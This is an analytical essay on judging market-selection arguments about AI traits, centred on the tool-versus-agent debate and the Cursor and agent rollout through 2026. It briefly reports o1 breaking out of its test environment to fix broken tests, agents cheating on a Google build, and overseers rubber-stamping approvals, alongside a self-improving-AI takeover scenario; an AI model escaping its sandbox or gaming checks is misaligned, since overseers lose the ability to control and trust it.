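# How reliable are market-selection arguments for predicting the properties of AI systems?

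## What a market-selection argument says, and how to score one

A market-selection argument is an argument that AI systems will have a certain trait because competition rewards those who build or use systems with it. A trait here is any property of an AI system that could have been different, such as whether it acts on its own or how warm its tone is. Writers on AI have used such arguments to predict whether AI will advise people or act for them, whether one general system or many specialised ones will do the work, whether artificial workers will have anything like human feelings, and whether customers will push developers towards safety or away from it. The same reasoning appears in disputes about selfish AI, about models that anyone can download versus models that a company keeps to itself, and about whether AI systems will continue to reason in text that people can read.

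For example, Anysphere's coding tool, Cursor, offered two ways of working in early 2025. Tab completion suggests the next stretch of code while the programmer types, and an agent takes an instruction and writes the code itself. Someone reasoning from competition could have predicted that agents would overtake tab completion, because a programmer who hands over whole tasks gets more done and will pay more for the tool. In March 2025 users of tab completion still outnumbered users of agents by two and a half to one, according to InfoQ (2026), but within about a year agents had overtaken it and Anysphere had rebuilt the product's interface around them. *Meet the new Cursor*, by the company's founders, Truell and Asif, describes the same change in their own work, where agents now write most of the code.

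So the prediction would have come true, but it is harder to say whether competition made it true, and whether the same reasoning would have worked for other traits. This matters because some people trust this kind of reasoning more than other forecasts about technology. O'Reilly, Strauss and colleagues (2024), in *To Better Forecast AI, We Need to Learn Where Its Money Is*, accept that experts have a terrible record of predicting where technology will go, but argue that one kind of risk is generally knowable in advance, the kind that arises when a company's way of making money conflicts with the interests of society.

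### The four premises

Spelled out, a market-selection argument needs four things to be true.

1. Developers can build at least two designs, A and B, which differ in the trait.
2. A earns more than B for the people who build, sell or use it.
3. Those earnings make A spread, so that its share of the systems in use rises.
4. Nothing stops the spread before the prediction falls due.

Arguments often omit even the claim about earnings. The essay *Incentives and Selection* criticizes many arguments about dangerous AI for showing only that a system could do something harmful, without addressing whether doing it would be profitable or whether the usual training methods favour systems that do it.

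When someone does supply the claim about earnings, it helps to identify the selection criterion, which is whatever actually makes one design spread faster than another. It may be profit, how much users like a product, or how easy a design is to train. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a survey by economists, mentions that one type of agent may beat another because consumers prefer it or because it exploits the other type strategically. Public rankings of models can also act as a criterion. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) points out that if a ranking gives more weight to a capability, developers gain more by improving it, other things being equal.

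The criterion can also change over time. O'Reilly and colleagues studied Amazon's product search, which at first won customers by finding them good products at low prices. Later, as growth slowed, advertising became the way to raise profit. In their data, the most-clicked sponsored products were on average 17% more expensive than the alternatives and ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own measures of quality, price and popularity. Amazon replied that the research overstated limited data. If the account is right, a forecaster who expected shops to compete to provide good results because shoppers want them would have been right for some years and wrong afterwards. The example supports the view that incentives matter, but it explains the change after the event, which is easier than predicting it.

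The last premise covers several obstacles. A law may forbid design A, a third design may overtake both, or B may persist through lock-in, where people keep a design because others already use it, even if a rival would be better.

### What can vary in an AI system

Whether developers have a real choice of designs depends on how they make the systems. Most of the AI systems in these disputes are language models, large neural networks that read and write text. Developers first pretrain the model to predict large amounts of human-made data, roughly "one internet's worth of text" in the words of the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They then post-train it to shape its behaviour and skills, including how it follows instructions, what tone it takes and what it refuses.

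Much post-training uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from a person, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly.

A foundation model is one large model that learns from broad data and that developers then adapt to many tasks. A modular system instead consists of parts that each do a narrower job and that a customer can swap or buy separately. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it, while the company behind a closed model keeps the weights and sells access.

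An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human approval of each step. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues define agents similarly, but add that an agent pursues its goals on behalf of a principal, the person or firm it works for. Tool AI gives information or advice and leaves every action to a person. Cursor's tab completion is close to tool AI, because the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion.

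These distinctions matter because some traits are much cheaper to vary than others. A developer can change a model's tone in post-training or by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. Pretraining costs far more, and developers repeat it less often. The AI Futures Project thinks that OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were probably different continuations of a single pretrained model. A trait that comes from learning on human text will therefore tend to appear in every product on the market, whether or not any customer asked for it, which leaves little variation for competition to act on.

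### Failure, copying and anticipation

"Selection" can mean at least three processes. Firms with worse designs may fail, leaving the market to the others. Firms may survive by copying better designs. Or developers may choose a design before any customer has paid for it, because they think it will sell. The economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman popularized the idea of selection among firms in the mid-twentieth century, and the evidence on how well it works is mixed.

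*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates that failure and copying need no foresight. The experiment used populations of twenty agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. Each round, every agent earned 100 units for submitting an answer to an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. When an agent ran out of money, it left the market and was replaced by an agent with a reworded copy of a successful agent's prompt. No agent had information about the rules or its own performance.

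After 25 rounds, averaged over ten runs, accuracy in the market with fines had risen from 37% to 94%. In the market that charged for tokens, output fell from 309 tokens per problem to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The surviving prompts there included lines such as "You are a silent calculator". That market didn't reward wrong answers, but models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps, so charging for tokens also reduced accuracy.

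This experiment used a small artificial market with one model and one kind of task, and the researchers chose the selection criterion. Customers who can check their sums would stop buying from a calculator that is wrong nine times in ten. But the experiment shows that a trait can spread because it occurs alongside another trait that people pay for. A forecaster who asks only whether customers want the trait will miss such cases, which are most likely where customers cannot or do not check the work.

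For the largest AI models, developers anticipating demand probably matters more than firms failing. Few companies can train such models, so there are few firms to eliminate, and each has to decide what to build long before it has sales figures. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives this type of explanation when it says that laboratories are trying to build agents because "it makes business sense" and users want them. Anticipation can spread a trait very quickly, but a developer may expect demand that never appears, and then the trait spreads for a while without being profitable.

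All three processes differ from the selection that happens during training. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call gradient descent the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to improve its score on the training objective. They expect that developers and users replacing systems based on their performance after release could become more relevant. The two kinds of selection can lead to different traits, because a profitable trait may be hard to train, and training may produce a trait that no one stood to profit from.

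### How fast a better design spreads

Suppose that A and B are the only designs, and that in each period A grows by a factor of (1 + r) relative to B. A's odds are its share divided by B's share, so a design with 1% of the market has odds of 1 to 99. Each period multiplies the odds by (1 + r):

odds after n periods = starting odds × (1 + r)ⁿ

For a share to grow from 1% to 50%, the odds must rise from 1/99 to 1, a factor of 99. This takes ln 99 ÷ ln(1 + r) periods, which is about 48 at r = 10% and about 11 at r = 50%. If each period is a quarter of a year, that is about 12 years at 10% and less than 3 at 50%.

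| A's growth advantage per quarter (r) | Quarters from 1% to 10% | Quarters from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49 | 94 | 23.5 |
| 10% | 25 | 48 | 12 |
| 20% | 13 | 25 | 6.3 |
| 50% | 6 | 11 | 2.8 |

The only claim in a typical market-selection argument is that A earns more than B. In the formula, that makes r greater than zero, which is enough to determine which eventually wins but leaves the timing almost entirely open. The value of r is also not simply the difference in profit, because extra profit turns into extra growth only as firms reinvest it, customers switch or rivals copy.

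The middle column matters for anyone scoring a prediction early. At a 10% advantage per quarter, A has only about 9% of the market after six years, which is half the time it needs to draw level. An observer at that point would probably call the argument a failure. Once A has drawn level, the same advantage takes it from 50% to 99% in another 12 years.

Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, proposed the continuous version of the rule and reported that it fitted data on a wide variety of substitutions remarkably well. In their model, the new technology's share s follows ds/dt = ks(1 − s), which produces an S-shaped curve. The constant k corresponds to ln(1 + r), and the model assumes that it stays the same once substitution has begun.

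That assumption does not always hold. *Universal Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems* (2017) tracked handset changes by 3.6 million people over more than a decade, and also looked at cars and smartphone apps. Early growth in these markets followed a power law, in which share rises in proportion to time raised to a fixed exponent, so the percentage growth rate falls over time. With an exponent of 2.5, a product with a 1% share after one year reaches 5.7% after two years and 15.6% after three. Someone who fitted the constant-r rule to the first two figures would expect 26% in the third year. The rule is useful for showing how much a predicted date depends on r, but it is risky to rely on it for the date itself.

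### Rules for scoring

Forecasters who grade their own predictions repeatedly find that they misjudge timing more than direction. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with predictions for the following year, has graded 69 of its own forecasts: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It describes the common fault of the misses as "Timing, more than direction." In 2023, for example, it predicted that a group would spend over a billion dollars on training a single model. It graded this a miss a year later, but the prediction later came true. The AI Futures Project found something similar in February 2026 when it graded *AI 2027*, its detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. Most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 were on pace, but the quantitative measures had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted speed.

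Both groups scored their own work, which calls for some caution. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) had volunteers assess the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts, which did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate. Outsiders have also scored some market-selection arguments, including those in the debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

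Armstrong and colleagues insist that a fair score uses the prediction as its author wrote it at the time, ignoring later clarifications, because people misremember their own forecasts as better than they were. The scorer then has to find the version that could turn out false, without overstating an argument they dislike or narrowing one they favour. They give the example of the philosopher John Lucas, who held that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain statement about itself. Nobody can test that directly. The weaker claim that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI is testable, but it is much less than Lucas wanted to prove.

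An argument's conditions and exceptions are part of its prediction. Many market-selection arguments have the form "if developers can build X cheaply, then Y will follow", and these remain untested if nobody has built X. Scoring also depends on whether the prediction is about what could happen or what must happen. Armstrong and colleagues judged that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's paper on the drives of advanced AI was far better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must. A scorer who ignores that difference can choose to count almost any argument as a hit or a miss.

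A prediction should also be compared with a rival prediction. If the author was arguing against someone, the opponent's prediction is the natural rival. Otherwise, the rival is a baseline forecast, a simple prediction made without the argument under test, such as that today's leading design will keep leading. The State of AI Report rejects the coin flip as a benchmark because most of its forecasts concern unusual events, and anyone could score well by predicting that nothing unusual would happen. A market-selection argument, by contrast, may predict something that was already likely. If a trait was already spreading when the author wrote, extending the trend would have given the same answer, so the reasoning about competition deserves little credit.

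The last rule, which is the hardest to apply, is that a predicted change does not count as an effect of the market if something else caused it. Pilgrim and colleagues could check this because they ran a third population with no prices and no bankruptcies, in which agents dropped out at random. Output rose from 312 tokens to 443 in the market with fines, but it also rose from 310 to 383 in the unpriced population, and the gap between the two at the end was small enough to be chance. They therefore do not attribute the rise in the market with fines to selection, though they do attribute the other three changes in their two markets to it.

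Real markets offer no such control. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* warns that causes are particularly hard to separate here because competition and model development evolve together. Armstrong and colleagues propose a test that can partly substitute for a control, which is to imagine that history had gone slightly differently and ask whether the prediction would still have come true. For a market-selection argument, the change to imagine is weaker competition. If a single laboratory with no rivals would have built the same thing, competition was probably not the cause.

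### The four-part verdict

These rules lead to a verdict with four parts. The scorer records whether the trait spread relative to the alternative (direction); when it spread, and whether that fits any date the author gave (timing); whether competition spread it, and through which process (cause); and where it did not spread (scope). An argument that gave no date gets no credit for timing. A single grade would hide too much. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that in 2025 coding agents would begin to transform programming while agents sold as personal assistants would struggle to find users. The AI Futures Project's review judged both parts broadly correct, so "agents will spread" was true of programming but not yet of personal assistance.

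Someone who bet on agents at Cursor in March 2025 would have been right about the direction. The odds in favor of agents rose from 1:2.5 to better than even in about a year, which implies a growth advantage of at least 26% per quarter if each user counts for one mode or the other. The bettor would deserve credit for the timing too only if they had expected an advantage of that size.

The cause of the shift to agents is less clear. Users who found agents more productive had reason to switch, and Anysphere had reason to build what they would pay for. But a model has to be good enough before anyone can usefully delegate to it, and better training could have brought agents into use even with much less competition. *Aren’t AIs just tools?* gives both explanations, saying of the second that AIs tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. The case also covers only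 the users of one company's product, all of whom had already chosen an AI coding tool and could still switch back to the older editor.

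## Agents or tools: would competition take people out of the loop?

Writers on AI have long disagreed about whether advanced systems would be tools that advise people or agents that act for them. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 and 2012 that people should picture advanced AI as an adviser. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, later replied that competition would favour agents over tools, and that agents would also become more intelligent. If Gwern was right, people would gradually leave the loop, meaning AI systems would stop waiting for someone to approve each action.

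### Google Maps as the default picture

The Singularity Institute was a nonprofit that worked on making future AI safe. As Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell understood it, the institute expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way, to pursue a goal by acting in the world. He argued about this by email with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who thought the institute's work was important (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky described an AGI that would instead work like Google Maps. The user enters a goal, and the program works out the best way to reach it and displays the result. The user can then add constraints, ask again or ignore the advice.

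A year later, Karnofsky (2012) defined the two designs in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*. Both use the data they have to calculate which action would maximize some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows a person the calculation and the likely effects of the action and its alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculating from the acting, they can write a tool by replacing the instructions that execute the action with instructions that explain it.

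Karnofsky thought this "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work", because practically all existing software could run as a tool and usually did, and because such software kept surpassing people in new fields. He also suspected, without much confidence, that any intelligent system has to list and score possible actions before it executes one, so it could naturally be stopped before it acts. His reasons amount to a forecast that AI will keep working the way software has, and none of them concerns what customers would pay for, so his view is a good baseline for judging Gwern's.

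Karnofsky accepted that people could give a tool more freedom to collect data by dropping human review of particular steps once it was clear that those steps worked. He also accepted that someone might launch an agent in a race for power, but thought the right response was security measures to stop them.

Tallinn had already raised the competitive objection in the emails. He pointed out that anyone could turn the tool into an agent by adding a short program that repeatedly asks for the best action and carries it out. If several groups ran such systems, each would face enormous pressure to cut the time its system spent waiting for a person. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure but thought it hardly mattered, because he expected the first reckless owner of such a system to take control before rivals could compete. He also said that connecting Google Maps to a car so that it did the driving was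 neither easy "nor tempting to any reasonable person".

So they disagreed partly about whether there would be a market. If one owner wins at once, that owner has no faster rival to worry about and has time to read the advice before acting on it. When many developers compete, as they have in AI, waiting costs money. Readers who discussed the 2012 post in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* made a similar point. One listed self-driving cars, trading algorithms and autopilots as cases where speed and ability gave people a strong reason to hand over control.

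### Gwern's economic argument

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* turned these scattered objections into a general prediction. The essay was online by August 2017, and Gwern has revised it since, so some of its examples are newer than its main argument. It starts from what customers want. A driver wants to arrive without driving, rather than to get good advice about the route, and an investor wants profits rather than excellent advice about which share to buy for a few microseconds. A tool provides only the advice, so a person still has to act on it.

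People are also slow. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much this matters. If a person accounts for a share h of the time that a task takes, and the AI's part of the task becomes s times faster, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/s)

The speed-up can never exceed 1/h, however large s becomes. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, then h is 0.5, and a better program can never make the firm trade more than twice as fast as it does now. If the overseer takes only a tenth of the time, removing that person raises output by only about 11% (Gwern gives 10%, which is the reduction in time).

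But the person's share of the time grows as the AI improves. Suppose that an AI works on a task for nine hours and a person then checks the result for one hour:

| AI's time | Person's time | Output without the check, compared with output with it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | 1 hour | 1.1 times |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 times |
| 6 minutes | 1 hour | 11 times |

The person works at the same speed throughout, and the AI need not become more accurate. This is why Gwern expected the pressure to increase over time, and why a firm might eventually replace the person with an AI that is worse in most respects but much faster or cheaper.

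Amdahl's law describes a single task done in sequence, however, and many firms can get around the delay from human checks. They can hire more people to do the checking, or let the AI begin the next task while the last one waits for approval. They still pay wages for the checks, but the checks no longer slow them down. The argument from Amdahl's law is therefore strongest where delay does the most harm, as in trading, where a decision that arrives a second late may be worthless. It is weaker for work such as contracts, which can usually wait until morning with little loss.

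Gwern also argued that people contribute less as the AI gets better. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the play to several programs and picked among their suggestions. By around 2007, players increasingly won because the human on the other side made a mistake, sometimes as trivial as a misclick. People can also remain in the loop without doing much. The US Air Force found it hard to hire and keep enough people to oversee its drones, and Gwern saw signs that operational pressure was leading the overseers to give approval without real scrutiny.

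Gwern wrote that unusual situations, regulation, fear of rare disasters, and fear that many systems would fail in the same way (for example, if someone hacked a whole fleet of drones) may slow or stop the adoption of agents, although "the pressure will always be there". That last claim is hard to test, because it could be true even if nobody adopted an agent. The testable version is that people will systematically prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse".

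### When a human check pays for itself

How much worse is "considerably"? For a firm that can add or drop a human check, a simple rule gives an answer. It should keep the check while:

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of the check

Suppose that a check costs $20, each wrong action costs $1,000, and the checker catches 60% of the errors. At an error rate of 5%, the check saves $30 on average and is worth keeping. At 2%, it saves only $12, and the firm does better without it. The break-even point is an error rate of about 3.3%. The other terms can change the answer too:

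| Change from the 5% example | Average saving per check | Worth $20? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30 | Yes |
| Error rate falls to 2% | $12 | No |
| Checker becomes inattentive and catches only 30% | $15 | No |
| Firm bears only $300 of each $1,000 loss | $9 | No |
| Error rate falls to 0.1%, but each error costs $100,000 | $60 | Yes |

Only the second row shows the hopeful case, in which people leave the loop because the AI has become reliable. The check also becomes unprofitable when the checker is inattentive, and the firm then removes a person even though the AI is no safer than before. When other people bear most of the loss, the firm drops a check that is still worth $30 to society. Liability law can reverse that decision by making the firm pay for that loss.

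The rule works with averages, so it handles rare disasters badly. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes because of faulty software. Gwern cites the case as unsurprising, since no firm in that business could stay profitable with many people in its loops. But a person approving each trade would have been a poor safeguard anyway, and an automatic halt on trading after unusual losses would have worked better. Firms therefore have options between having a person approve every trade and having nobody watch.

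Customers make a similar calculation. Shahidi and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect people to use agents to make better decisions, but also to make similar or even worse ones with far less effort. If someone spends an hour worth $50 to get a result worth $200, they gain $150. If an agent that costs $1 gets a result worth $170, they gain $169. By this reasoning, people can choose to give work to an agent that is clearly worse at it than they are.

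The possible gains for a whole economy are large. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2025), models a Tool World, in which AI only makes people more productive, and an Agent World, in which it can also replace them. In the Tool World, the labour that produces goods is A × L, where A is the level of technology and L is the number of human workers. In the Agent World, it is A × (L + ωN), where N is the number of AI agents and ω is the work each does compared with a person. Firms can add agents by buying computing power, so the number of people no longer limits growth.

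In simulations of 2025 to 2045, the Agent World's economy grew faster than the Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year (median 2.6), and by 2045 it was on average more than three times as large. A steady gap of 3.8 points would only about double its relative size in 20 years, so a minority of simulations with explosive growth must be raising the average size ratio. The Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the simulations, because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

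These figures show how much the choice between agents and tools could matter, not which one firms will choose. Sytsma assumed that agents would be safe, that the transition would cost nothing, and that each agent would do at least as much as one person. He presented the two worlds as extremes, not predictions. The faster growth also follows largely from the model's assumptions, which limit the Tool World to the human workforce and remove that limit in the Agent World. And the gain goes to the economy as a whole, while a market-selection argument requires individual firms or customers to gain from switching. When agents made up between 10% and 50% of researchers in the model, growth improved only slightly, and the large gains came above 90%. If that is right, an economy that keeps people in most of its research would gain little from the agents it uses.

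### Gwern's argument about intelligence

Gwern thought the familiar economic argument mattered less than a second one. The second is that even someone who only wants good answers should prefer an agent, because being able to choose actions helps a system learn and think.

Part of the argument is purely logical. An agent can always decline to act and report its answer instead, so it can do everything a tool can do, and sometimes more. Gwern adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. This condition matters a lot in practice, because an agent that acts at the wrong moment is worse than a tool that cannot act.

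The rest of the argument is that a program can learn more efficiently if it chooses its own examples. Suppose a program has to find the point on a scale from 0 to 1 where safe doses become dangerous, to within 0.01. It needs roughly 100 examples if they are picked at random, but only about seven if it can choose which dose to test next, because it can then halve the remaining range each time. Gwern finds the same advantage at many levels. A neural network can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on and how long to compute before answering. During training, a system can choose which examples to learn from, and other programs can choose the network's design. Outside the computer, an agent can run experiments to get data that nobody has collected.

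The Go program AlphaGo illustrates the last kind of gain. Its developers first trained it to predict the moves in records of human games, which brought it to professional level. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, when it could try positions and tactics that were not in the records. Gwern writes that a tool "cannot lift itself up by its bootstraps", because it only makes its best guess from the data it already has.

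Karnofsky had considered this kind of learning and rejected it as a route to general intelligence. He wrote to Tallinn that a program can learn chess by trial and error because programmers can simulate chess completely, but that to learn general intelligence this way, it would seem to need a perfect simulation of the entire real world.

Gwern's argument defines an action too broadly. Karnofsky's tool could do most of the things given as examples, such as concentrating on part of an image or computing for longer, and still only display a route. These examples support the claim that making choices helps a system think, but they do not show that anyone has to leave the loop. The argument bears on human approval only when the useful action happens in the outside world, such as searching the web or running a program to see whether it works. In those cases, a person who approved every step would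 slow down the system's learning as well as its work.

### Large predictors and slow institutions

The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Gwern that most of the intelligence would come from systems that do not act. He accepted that people would build useful agents and that tools alone could not bring the same economic benefits. But he argued that training on fixed data needs far fewer resources per step than acting and waiting for a reward, so developers would use most of their computing power for prediction. He called GPT-3.5, the kind of model behind the first version of ChatGPT, an "intelligence forklift" with a light adapter attached. The forklift was the pretrained predictor, whose training had used 99.9% of the computing power, and the adapter was the further training that made it a useful chatbot.

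Barak's reply doesn't address the economic argument, since a firm can still connect a tool to a trading account and remove the trader. It does challenge the argument about intelligence, because if prediction on fixed data produces most of a system's ability, a tool loses little ability by being unable to act. But the share of computing power spent on a stage of training is an imperfect measure of what that stage contributes, since a small amount of additional training can determine whether a model can finish a task.

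The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argued that organizations would take decades to adopt AI, especially where errors are dangerous. In an earlier study, they had collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. They also described a sepsis-detection tool, sold by the health-software company Epic, that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The test inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor already suspected sepsis.

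Narayanan and Kapoor, however, largely agree with Gwern about having a person approve each action. They expect that if a person must review every decision, usually either that person will end up approving them without real scrutiny or the system will lose to a less safe competitor. They disagree with Gwern about what would replace this review. They think firms can audit systems before use, monitor them during use, limit what they can access, and have them refer uncertain decisions to a person. They think market forces will favour such controls, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth using.

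That is also a market-selection argument, and their best evidence for it comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which expanded cautiously and had the best safety results, became the market leader. Its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety helped cause these outcomes, although regulators' power to withdraw licences also played a part. They accept that social media went differently, because people find it much harder to trace a harm to a recommendation algorithm than to a car. In terms of the rule for human checks, social media companies often don't bear the consequences of their errors the way carmakers do.

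### From chatbots to agents, 2022–2026

For about two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the leading AI products fit Karnofsky's picture quite well. A person asked a question, the chatbot answered, and the person decided what to do with the answer. The models had learned mostly from fixed text, as Barak emphasized, but they could already imitate agents. In a remark added to the essay, Gwern noted how well GPT-3, a model from 2020, could do this after learning only to predict text.

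Programmers soon tried to use that ability. AutoGPT, an open-source program from early 2023, gave GPT-4 a goal, had it divide the goal into steps, and fed the result of each step back into the model. This was essentially the short program that Tallinn had described in 2011. AutoGPT attracted enormous attention, but it often repeated itself or lost track of its goal, and few people found a regular use for it.

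Compounding errors explain much of the failure. If an agent completes each step correctly 95% of the time and cannot repair its mistakes, it finishes a 20-step task only 36% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 82% of the time, and at 99.9%, 98%. A chatbot with the same 95% accuracy is useful because a person reads each answer and discards the bad ones. Until about 2024, then, agents were considerably worse than tools for most work, and Gwern did not expect people to choose agents when that was so.

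Reinforcement learning improved the models in the meantime. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by this method to reason at length before answering. Developers trained such models mainly on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The models became much better at answering hard questions and at persisting with a task. According to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, although OpenAI had not released it as an agent.

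This fits Gwern's argument about intelligence better than the chatbot years did, because the models gave better answers after learning from the results of their own attempts. Karnofsky was right that nobody could simulate the whole world, but automatic checks in a few fields were enough for a great deal of progress. Barak's point still partly holds, because the method worked well on models already trained on vast amounts of human text. But his figure of 99.9% was out of date by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4 and described its reinforcement learning as running at the scale of pretraining.

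Products that acted on their own followed quickly. Google's Deep Research, which Shahidi and colleagues use as their main example, searches the web repeatedly, evaluates what it finds and assembles a report, with no one overseeing the intermediate steps. It acts as an agent while gathering information, but it is still partly a tool because the user decides what to do with the report. Programming agents went further and changed the code themselves. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor still described a gap between capability and reliability as a major barrier to useful agents, and thought AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest. Within about a year, agents had overtaken tab completion at Cursor.

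By May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and several colleagues saw "mounting evidence" that agents could work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. Their example was Google's report that a team of a few dozen agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Google said no one guided or corrected the agents during the final run, but did not make clear whether anyone had approved steps or restarted agents by hand. The instructions ran to many thousands of lines, and Google had added measures against cheating after an earlier run. Even if people were out of the loop while the agents worked, the task had to be specified at length beforehand. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted in 2025 that specifying tasks would become a larger part of people's jobs.

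Personal assistants came later than coding agents. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta's agent, Muse, had more than 10 million account holders in the United States and Canada after a month and a half (CNA, October 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). People can set up an account without delegating work to the agent, so this figure is better evidence of interest than of regular use. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 for customers on its more expensive plans, and on December 2 opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, December 2026) reported that Dots can browse, send email and make purchases through the accounts that a user connects.

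The supply of computing power has grown as well. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated how much agent work all the AI chips sold to date could support, and found that it grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, mostly because of newer chips. Epoch expects growth to slow. The estimate is of how many agents the world could run, and doesn't measure how many of their actions a person approves first.

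### Verdict

Gwern's economic argument was right about the direction of change. By December 2026 agents had become central to programming and were spreading to online research and personal errands, and Karnofsky's baseline, in which AI would go on working like Google Maps, no longer described the newest products. Waymo had built a business on programs that drive the car, which Karnofsky had given as an example of something no reasonable person would find tempting. Gwern deserves credit for this prediction, because extending the trend in software would have given the opposite answer. Gwern's argument about intelligence was partly right. Learning from the results of actions did make models better at answering questions, but those models had first been trained to predict fixed data, and that training had made them much more capable than Gwern's picture of the helpless tool suggested.

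**Timing.** Gwern gave no date for either prediction, so neither earns credit for timing. At least seven years passed between the essay and the first widely useful agents, and anyone who built a business on agents in 2023 because competition favoured them would have been too early. The timing depended almost entirely on when agents would stop being considerably worse, which the economic argument didn't address.

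Competition probably sped up the shift from tools to agents more than it caused it. Meta and OpenAI are competing for the same customers, and companies built these agents because they expected people to pay for finished work. But a single laboratory without rivals would have had the same customers, and would have wanted agents for its own research. Selection among products contributed even less to the gains in intelligence. Developers adopted reinforcement learning because it raised their models' scores, and more capable agents were partly a by-product.

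Agents spread first where people can easily test the result and undo a mistake, as a programmer can by running the code and restoring the old version. Shahidi and colleagues had expected agents to spread first in high-stakes markets that already use human intermediaries, such as property and recruitment. They were writing about agents that buy and sell, so the early spread of agents in programming does not refute their prediction, but someone applying the rule for human checks would have identified programming sooner.

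Where errors do more harm, people have kept more of the decisions. Airliners still fly with two pilots despite decades of capable autopilots, and regulators still review medical devices that use AI before hospitals can buy them. Gwern listed these exceptions, but Narayanan and Kapoor better predicted their extent. Legal limits can also weaken. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited the European Union's AI Act as one of the limits on high-risk uses, but the EU has since postponed the Act's requirements for those uses to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

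## One general system or many specialised ones

Whether they build tools or agents, developers could build one system that does every job or many systems that each do a narrow one. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a single mind to pull far ahead of everything else. Robin Hanson expected an economy of AI systems, made by many firms, that would share parts and improve together. They argued about this on a blog in 2008 and in person in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints both exchanges. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler developed a more detailed picture close to Hanson's.

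Each picture combines claims about competition with claims about how intelligence works. Only the claims about competition can count for or against market-selection reasoning, so it helps to separate the two kinds of claim before scoring either picture.

### A mind in a basement or a market in parts

Yudkowsky expected a research project to build the first AI that could improve its own design. Each improvement would help it find the next, and within weeks it might go from unnoticed to more powerful than the rest of the world. His main precedent was the human brain. He pointed out that chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as people, yet people do better in every branch of science. He guessed that researchers needed about ten more insights, each as big as Judea Pearl's work on causality, to build a machine that crossed the threshold separating humans from chimpanzees.

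Competition plays almost no part in this argument. In it, a single mind wins because a few insights about design matter more than anything else and because each improvement makes the next easier, whether or not customers pay for it. The closest thing to an economic premise is that AI projects had little to trade. They mostly wrote their own code, and Yudkowsky compared them to species, which share genes only within the species. A project that found an improvement would therefore struggle to sell it to another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised a similar picture in *Superintelligence* (2014), although he also considered worlds with many competing AIs.

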